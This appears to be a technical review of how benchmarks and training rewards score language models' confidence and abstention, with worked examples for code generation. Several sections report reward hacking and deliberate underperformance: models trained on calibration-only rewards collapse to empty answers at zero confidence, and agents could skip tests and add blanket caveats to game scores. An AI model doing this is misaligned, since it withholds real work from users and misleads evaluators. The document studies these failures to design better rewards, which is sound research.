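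Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of HumanEval.

The argument applies only partly to warnings about code. A grader may reject a factual answer for hedging between two dates, but tests run only the program. Pass/fail tests therefore discourage a model from declining to write code, but they neither reward nor punish it for adding a warning.

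### A penalty with a stated threshold

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, but here the threshold sets the penalty for a wrong answer, at t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

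p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so t is the break-even point. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and brings back pass/fail grading.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The preprint prints 2, which is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, corrects it to 3 when testing the same instruction. (This is a separate project from the study of LLM judges by Moon and colleagues.)

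Other researchers write the rule differently. These are three versions at t = 0.75:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, with the penalty corrected | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Main version that Moon tested | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second row is the first multiplied by 1 − t, and the third is the second plus t, so the break-even point is 0.75 in all three. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its probability of success, and this applies to all three rows.

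Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, because no model can be best under every hidden penalty unless it is always right. A single model can adapt to different thresholds if they are stated. They also propose adding thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because a separate test of honesty has little influence when most prominent tests reward guessing.

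Faulty tests would cause more trouble under such a rule than they do now. Suppose the tests reject every patch on 30% of a benchmark's tasks, and an agent can't tell which tasks those are. Even an agent that always writes correct patches would have only a 70% chance of passing each task, so at t = 0.75 it should decline them all. An evaluator would have to repair the tests before adding a penalty of this size.

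### Two models on one hundred tasks

Suppose two models each write programs for 100 tasks, and 60 of each model's programs pass. Model A states 0.95 every time. Model B states 0.9 for 50 programs, of which 47 pass, and 0.3 for the other 50, of which 13 pass. Their Brier scores are:

- A: (60 × 0.0025 + 40 × 0.9025)/100 = 0.3625
- B: (47 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 13 × 0.49 + 37 × 0.09)/100 = 0.126

With a threshold of 0.75, Model A submits all 100 programs, because 0.95 is above the threshold. It scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. Model B submits only the 50 programs it rated at 0.9 and scores 47 − 3 × 3 = 38.

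| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, both submit everything | 60 | 60 | tie |
| Pass/fail, B declines its doubtful 50 | 60 | 47 | A |
| Threshold 0.5 | 20 | 44 | B |
| Threshold 0.75 | −60 | 38 | B |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.3625 | 0.126 | B |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 1.23 | 0.41 | B |

Once B declines its doubtful tasks, pass/fail grading puts A first, although A's users receive 40 wrong programs and B's users receive three.

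B's caution has a drawback too, since it withholds 13 programs that work. If each error loses λ points, submitting the doubtful 50 would add 13 − 37λ to its score. That is positive only if λ is below about 0.35, which corresponds to a threshold of 26%, the pass rate of those programs. A should therefore rank first only when the penalty for an error is about a third of the reward for a success, or less. B can also be too cautious. With a threshold of 0.9 it would decline everything and score 0, because its highest stated confidence is 0.9, which isn't above the threshold. Its confident programs pass 94% of the time, so submitting them would have earned 20 points.

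Recalibration would remove A's overconfidence. If A stated a confidence of 0.6 for every program, its Brier score would improve to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.75, it would decline every task and score 0. B would still score better because its confidence shows which programs are likely to fail.

### How heavy the penalty should be for code

The choice between the Brier score, log loss and a single threshold depends on which thresholds matter. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, and the Brier score is a simple example. In one version of the threshold rule, a program is released if the model's stated confidence p is above the threshold t. A released program earns 1 − t if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. A wrong program is released at every threshold below p, so it loses p²/2 on average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right program is withheld at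 every threshold above p, so it forgoes (1 − p)²/2 on average. Both amounts are half the Brier penalty.

The Brier score gives all confidence thresholds equal weight. Log loss weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasises those near 0 and 1. Scoring at a fixed threshold of 0.75 puts all the weight on that threshold, so a wrong program loses 3 points whether the model was 76% or 99% sure.

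For code, the appropriate threshold depends largely on how soon somebody catches the error. Suppose a working program saves its user 30 minutes. Dividing the time an error wastes by those 30 minutes gives the penalty (all the times are invented):

| How the error comes to light | Time lost | Penalty | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail at once | 3 minutes | 0.1 | 9% |
| A reviewer finds it | 30 minutes | 1 | 50% |
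| Users find it after release | 9 hours | 18 | 95% |

With a fast and thorough set of tests, even a program with a 10% chance of working is worth trying. In most projects, though, tests catch only some of the errors. If tests catch 80%, reviewers catch 15% and users find 5%, the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.13, and a program needs a 53% chance of working to break even. The errors that reach users account for about four fifths of that penalty, so the estimate depends heavily on a rate that few teams will know precisely.

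A confident error should be penalized more than a hedged one because, although the program is equally wrong in both cases, a warning can lead somebody to check it sooner. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and would reliably find an error that would otherwise waste nine hours. The check is worth making if the chance of failure is above 10/540, or about 2%. For code that nobody else will examine before release, the difference between 97% and 99.9% confidence therefore matters much more than the difference between 40% and 60%, which both call for a check. Log loss suits such code better than the Brier score, and the threshold should be high. A low threshold is more sensible for a throwaway script that its user runs immediately.

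The comparison assumes that declining has no downside for the user. That is roughly true if the model declines straight away, but an agent that gives up after working for an hour has used an hour of the user's time.

Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider such a penalty impractical because the harms vary with the task and the user. An evaluator of coding models can at least report scores at several thresholds, since the models' ranking may depend on which threshold is used.

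In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) test three products that answer questions using a collection of documents. They work for a company that sells one of the three. They deducted 4 points for each error, so answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. The system built on Gemini answered the most questions correctly (96.8%), but OpenAI's came first on the penalised score with 94.8% correct, because it declined more often and made fewer errors. The published scores also include an extra penalty for answering questions that the documents didn't cover. Without that extra penalty, the published rates give OpenAI's system about 0.87 points per question and Gemini's 0.85. If each error lost 1 point instead of 4, Gemini's system would lead by 0.94 to 0.93.

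### Credit for a caveat

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question, and that their rule scores only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". In code, the usual hedge is a remark beside the program.

Many such remarks are blanket caveats, such as "Please test this before using it". If an evaluator reduces the penalty for a wrong program that came with a caveat, but doesn't lower the score of a correct program that had one, a model scores best by adding a caveat to every program.

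The scoring must therefore deduct points for a caveat on a program that works. Suppose a caveat saves g points on a wrong program and loses h points on a correct one. If the program works with probability p, adding the caveat raises the expected score only when (1 − p)g > ph, or p < g/(g + h). With g = 3 and h = 1, a model should add the caveat only when its chance of success is below 75%.

An evaluator can also assign the caveat a probability, as with any other hedging phrase, using the pass rate of the programs that carry it. If Model A replaced its "95% sure" with the same caveat on all 100 programs, the caveat would count as a forecast of 0.6 and the skill score would be zero. So a blanket caveat deserves more credit than a false claim of 95%, but no more than a constant forecast gets.

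A specific caveat can do better. Suppose a model writes a program that schedules meetings and adds "time zones untested". There seems to be no standard way to score such a remark, but an evaluator can split the hidden tests into those that involve time zones and those that don't, and treat each group as a separate event. Suppose the model is 95% sure of the ordinary tests, and the evaluator counts the caveat as 50% for the time-zone tests. Without the caveat, the 95% would apply to both groups. The average Brier costs would be:

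| Result | With the caveat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the time-zone tests fail | 0.126 | 0.453 |
| Only the other tests fail | 0.576 | 0.453 |
| Everything passes | 0.126 | 0.003 |

The caveat helps only when it identifies the part that fails. It lowers the expected penalty if the program's chance of passing the time-zone tests is below about 73%. A long list of unnecessary caveats would score badly, because each one adds a penalty whenever its part of the program works.

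The evaluator has to sort the tests into groups before reading the caveats. Otherwise, the evaluator could count almost any failure as predicted by a vague caveat such as "edge cases untested". Comparing failure rates also helps. If time-zone tests fail for 20% of all programs but for 60% of those with a caveat about time zones, the caveat is informative. If both rates are 20%, the caveat is only a mention of a well-known difficulty.

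A caveat should not change the code's score for correctness. If an agent says its code is "untested," an evaluator can check that claim against the record of the agent's run. If the agent could have spent a few seconds testing how the code handles time zones, it should have done so. Generous credit for caveats could encourage agents to skip such tests and write a warning instead.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

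A threshold in the instructions is useful only if models respond to it. Moon tested this in November 2026 on short factual questions, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main instruction was to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below t, with a stated score of t for abstaining.

With a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by declining every question. When they had to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right, so some of the low scores came from a lack of knowledge.

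Moon added one line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At t = 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never lead a model to answer more. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% might have concluded that the models were carefully following the rule.

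With the extra line, the models already declined 93% of questions at t = 0.5, which left little room for an increase, so they may have been consistent in one sense. But four other models declined between 38% and 66% with the same line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also tried giving the models the probability. Each prompt included a candidate answer and its chance of being correct, such as 80%, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model following the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually to the threshold also scores well below 1, but 0.037 is close to no response.

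Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some cases. Moon recalibrated the probability of "True" that each model gave its own answers, then kept only the answers with a probability above the threshold t. This kept 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it beat the "I abstain" wording for all 12 versions, but at the higher thresholds the gains were small or uncertain. When Moon calibrated on one set of questions and applied the result to a harder set, the score at 0.75 was lower than the score for declining every question.

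Larger models seem to respond somewhat more to the threshold. According to Moon, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models in a 2026 version of their work, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1, so answering beats declining only when p is above 70%. They also asked for a confidence number and gave the model some principles of honesty. On questions about mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% and got 35.5% of those wrong. Those answers averaged 0.29 points each, less than the 0.4 it would have received for declining. When simply instructed to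 say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29.0% of the questions and got 22.0% of those wrong, which works out at 0.56 points per answer under the same payoffs.

Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining influenced the models more than any other part of the prompt. Moon's results seem to conflict with this, since raising the threshold in the main instruction, which is itself the reward for abstaining, had almost no effect. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention may matter more than the size of the reward.

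Both experiments used factual questions, where declining is a natural reply. There is less evidence for code, but when Rathnasuriya and Yang told small models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, the models still submitted wrong programs.

### A factual benchmark that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Its questions cover precise facts in six fields, including software engineering. One question asks which JavaScript error a particular use of the `delete` operator causes. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly correct answer or an abstention earns 0. The total ranges from −100 to 100. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and is told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

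At first, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation of the score. But even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores are now much higher, even though the October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026, with a score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The difference implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The corresponding rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest on the list, is 4%.

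The ranking partly reflects the mild penalty, which puts the break-even point at 50%. A model with a 4% rate would need about 68% correct answers to match Claude Fable 5.2. If the penalty were 3 points per error, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43, and the other model would need only about 49% correct answers to match it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and the rate of avoiding wrong answers separately in the firm's overall index, with weights of 10% and 5%, so the index doesn't rely on one penalty.

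## Training for calibrated confidence and for declining a task

A scoring rule can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason, a model attempts each task many times and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the higher-reward kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the check is usually a set of tests, and an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

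This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. If a program has a 60% chance of passing, its expected reward is 0.6 whether the model adds "60% sure", "99% sure" or nothing, so training on this reward doesn't encourage the model to report uncertainty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It then answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, which is what a model with that accuracy would get if it always claimed to be certain. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, training barely changed the accuracy but raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

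### Adding the squared error to the reward

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer scores 0.9975 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.7975 at a confidence of 0.55. A wrong answer scores −0.9025 and −0.3025 at the same two confidence levels.

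Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as with the Brier score, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of success, p, which makes the expected reward p². With a 60% chance of success, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by finding a better answer. With an 80% chance of success, stating 80% gives an expected reward of 0.64.

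Like the Brier score, this reward is a mixture of threshold scores. It equals twice the average, over all thresholds t, of a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once.

### When failing on purpose pays

Suppose the reward measures only calibration, as −(q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A model can then get the highest possible reward, 0, by writing an empty function, which is certain to fail, and stating a confidence of 0. If it instead writes a program with probability p of passing and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 when p is 60%.

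The table gives the expected reward for an honest model under five schemes:

| Reward | 90% chance of success | 60% chance | 30% chance | Fails on purpose, states 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Squared error only | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
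| Correctness and log loss | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.31 | 0 |

A negative entry means the model would score higher by failing on purpose. This happens when the chance of success is below 50% with a doubled squared error, and below about 65% with log loss.

A larger reward for correctness can't fully fix the log version, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Even if a right answer earned 5 points instead of 1, failing on purpose would earn a higher expected score than trying on tasks with less than about a 2% chance of success. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, suggest giving the log term less weight and keeping the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203.

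In July 2026, the researchers tested such rewards on mathematics and HotpotQA questions. These are some of the accuracies of their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, after training. In the modified HotpotQA, they removed some paragraphs, including ones needed for the answer in the harder questions.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
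| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

Both pure calibration rewards greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while RLCR's combined reward kept it within about two points of training for correctness alone. With the doubled squared error, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the algebra predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

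The algebra shows when giving up would increase the reward, but a model may not learn to do so in training. Doubling the squared error did no damage on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time. With the log term weighted at about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all the sets.

A reward that is safe in theory can still train a model badly. One combination that Tan and colleagues proved safe penalises overconfidence especially heavily. The model trained with it scored only 29.2% on the hard DeepMath problems, though it did well elsewhere.

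Damani and colleagues had seen the same collapse earlier. They took the model that answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and continued training it with the squared error as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Applying the reward only to the text in which the model assessed its answer kept accuracy at 62.0%, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

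Another experiment combined correctness with log loss. In a guessing game that allowed invalid answers, the model gave one almost every time and scored 0%, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. On HotpotQA, it still scored 59.5% and showed no sign of this behavior.

### What RLCR achieved

RLCR greatly improved calibration at almost no cost in accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
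| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier scores convert to skill scores of about 0.11 for RLCR and −0.59 for training on correctness alone. The improvement therefore reflects more than lower average confidence, although a skill score of 0.11 is still modest.

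The HotpotQA model was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE on the six other sets was 0.21, which is still large, though the model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.46. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Without the analysis, their ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

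None of these experiments involved writing code. The same algebra applies to code, since tests also return a pass or a failure, but the model would learn the chance that its code passes the training tests, not the chance that the code is correct. Wen and colleagues' model was trained with two simple tests and learned to write convincing wrong programs. With RLCR, it would also have been rewarded for high confidence in those programs.

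### Rewarding coverage at a chosen risk

A system that can decline tasks needs confidence scores that rank its most reliable answers highest. Coverage is the share of tasks for which the system submits an answer, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Coverage at 5% risk is the largest coverage possible with a selective error rate of at most 5%.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 47 of those 50 pass. Submitting the 50 gives a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 6%. If the other programs have lower confidence, coverage at 5% risk is zero, because a confidence threshold can't separate the 50 from one another. If the model had instead given 30 of them a confidence of 0.95, with one failure, and the other 20 a confidence of 0.85, with two failures, coverage at 5% risk would be 30%.

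Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a model trained with RLCR on mathematics, which stated almost only round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. Their method, CARE, rewards each confidence by comparison with others:

1. Collect 384 recent answers to various questions and sort them by confidence.
2. For each of several risk levels, find the confidence threshold that gives the most coverage without exceeding that risk.
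3. Reward right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalise the reverse. The amount grows with the distance from the threshold.
4. Add a small reward for using varied confidence values.

CARE keeps RLCR's rewards for correctness and low squared error. On mathematics, coverage at 5% risk rose from 0.8% with RLCR to 42.4% with CARE, and accuracy was 73.1% for both. On HotpotQA, coverage rose from 34.7% to 74.7%. The model trained on HotpotQA also improved on other kinds of question, from 12.3% to 23.6%.

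Part of the gain came from avoiding round numbers. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the coverage rewards but kept the rewards for varied values, coverage on mathematics was 16.3%. Results were mixed for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, whose coverage at 5% risk reached 58.2% on HotpotQA but only 0.7% on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, the version trained on HotpotQA did worse than with RLCR (5.0% against 7.8%).

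Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest using CARE for coding agents but tested it only on mathematics and question answering. Their measure also gives slightly optimistic results, because they choose the best threshold using the correct answers to the test questions.

### Setting the threshold on held-out tasks

A team has to choose the confidence threshold before it knows which new programs are right. It can run the model on calibration tasks with trustworthy tests, record the model's confidence and results, and pick the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate.

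Choosing an acceptance threshold from a small calibration set is risky. If the true error rate were 5%, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no errors among 50 accepted programs. It takes 59 accepted programs without an error to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky result more likely.

Learn Then Test, a statistical procedure, accounts for both problems. For each candidate threshold, it calculates how likely such good results would be if the true risk were above the limit. It keeps only the thresholds for which this is very unlikely, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried. The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same source as the calibration tasks, but it is distribution-free, meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular pattern of errors or a well-calibrated model.

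A confidence threshold can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. Among the MBPP+ programs that Rathnasuriya and Yang studied, 65.9% passed overall, and 80.0% passed in the quarter where Qwen2.5-Coder was most confident. On BigCodeBench, none of the programs in its most confident tenth passed, so a threshold that looked useful on MBPP+ would have been worthless there.

### A guarantee for declining code tasks

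*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced CodeRefuser, which applies Learn Then Test to code. CodeRefuser is used to decide whether the model should decline a task, rather than whether one particular program is wrong.

In the main experiments, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test inputs for each task. Some inputs may be invalid, such as a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence, and correct programs can handle these differently. CodeRefuser therefore discards inputs that make many programs crash or produce widely varying outputs. It then groups the programs by their outputs on the remaining inputs. In one version, it declines the task if no group contains a large enough share of the programs.

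The researchers set the required share using calibration tasks that have real tests. They define risk as the chance that three randomly chosen programs all fail, which is 1 − pass@3. Under the default settings, the procedure ensures with 90% confidence that the average risk is at most 0.2.

That average counts every declined task as zero risk, so it isn't the failure rate on accepted tasks. If CodeRefuser declines 30% of tasks, the average risk on the other 70% could be as high as 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A method that declines 80% of tasks could meet the guarantee even if it failed every task it accepted. The procedure controls only the average, though Zhou and colleagues sometimes describe the guarantee as if it held for each task.

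The decline rate therefore matters as much as the guarantee. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, CodeRefuser had to decline 30% of tasks to meet the limit of 0.2, while a rule that used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the code's text is, had to decline more than 80%. This fits the earlier evidence that running programs is a better indicator of their correctness than token probabilities are.

CodeRefuser still declined many tasks unnecessarily. On HumanEval, the model's true risk was within the limit for 8% to 39% of the tasks CodeRefuser declined, depending on which model was used. For WizardCoder, the share was nearly four in ten.

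CodeRefuser can still wrongly accept a task when programs share a bug. Calibration partly accounts for this because some calibration tasks will also have shared bugs, but only if shared bugs are about as common in new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also calibrated on MBPP, tested on HumanEval, and reported no significant decline. That is roughly right for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so a company's own software would probably be a harder test. The method also needs tasks with predictable outputs, which rules out many interactive programs.

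### Leaving out the doubtful part

A system can leave a gap where it is unsure instead of declining the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with RisCoSet, which turns a program into a partial program that stands for every complete program that filling the gap could produce. These complete programs form a prediction set, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains a correct one.

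For example, the `True` in the second-to-last line of the all-pairs program from the start might be wrongly changed to `False`. If RisCoSet removes only that word, the prediction set contains the correct program. If it removes the whole function body, the set still contains a correct program, but the user gains almost nothing.

RisCoSet works on the program's syntax tree and keeps as many parts as it can while limiting their total improbability under the model. By default, it removes at most one branch of the tree. Learn Then Test sets the limit, using calibration tasks for which the model has written several correct programs, to account for tasks that have many correct solutions.

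The gaps can be very large. Xu and colleagues report detailed figures for a cheaper version on MBPP, which skips some test runs during calibration in exchange for a weaker guarantee:

| Guaranteed share of sets with a correct program | Share observed | Share of the syntax tree removed |
|---|---|---|
| 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% |
| 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% |
| 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% |

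The observed shares exceeded the guarantees, as they should. But at the strongest guarantee in the table, the user would have to rewrite nearly three quarters of the program. One likely reason is that RisCoSet uses token probabilities to decide what to remove. The guarantee holds even if those probabilities are a poor guide to errors, but RisCoSet then has to leave larger gaps.

A prediction set also doesn't show the user how to fill the gap. It is most useful when the gap is small and points a reviewer to the right place, much as a specific caveat would.

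### Asking, training or filtering

Telling the model that it may decline would take much less work, but the small models that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested this way still wrote wrong programs. That evidence is thin, as they show only one example. Still, such a prompt doesn't improve the model's ability to recognise which programs will fail, and CodeRefuser doesn't rely on the model to decide when to decline.

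A model can also be trained to decline. To compare this approach with RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This teaches the model only whether its chance of success is above or below 50%. When they asked the trained model for a confidence number, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR. They also warn that a model trained this way may stop attempting difficult questions and so never learn to solve them.

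*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared training the answering model with training a separate selector, which decides whether to release each answer. Both approaches used Qwen3-14B and factual questions. The selector learned from 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, it released 30.9% of answers with an error rate of 14.5%. Selecting answers by the original model's calibrated probability of "True" released 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. Reinforcement learning on the answering model brought no consistent gain, though each run was small, with about 12,000 generated responses.

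The selector did less well on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it beat the calibrated probability but scored below a system that declined every question. It was calibrated on TriviaQA, so this is another case where a threshold became less reliable when the task changed.

For short programs that a team can run safely, calibrated filtering is currently better supported by evidence than a prompt, but it takes a lot of running time. If an agent needs 15 minutes for one attempt at a repair, 64 attempts take 16 hours. A model trained with RLCR or CARE gives its confidence after a single attempt, which would take far less time if the results on mathematics and factual questions carry over to code.
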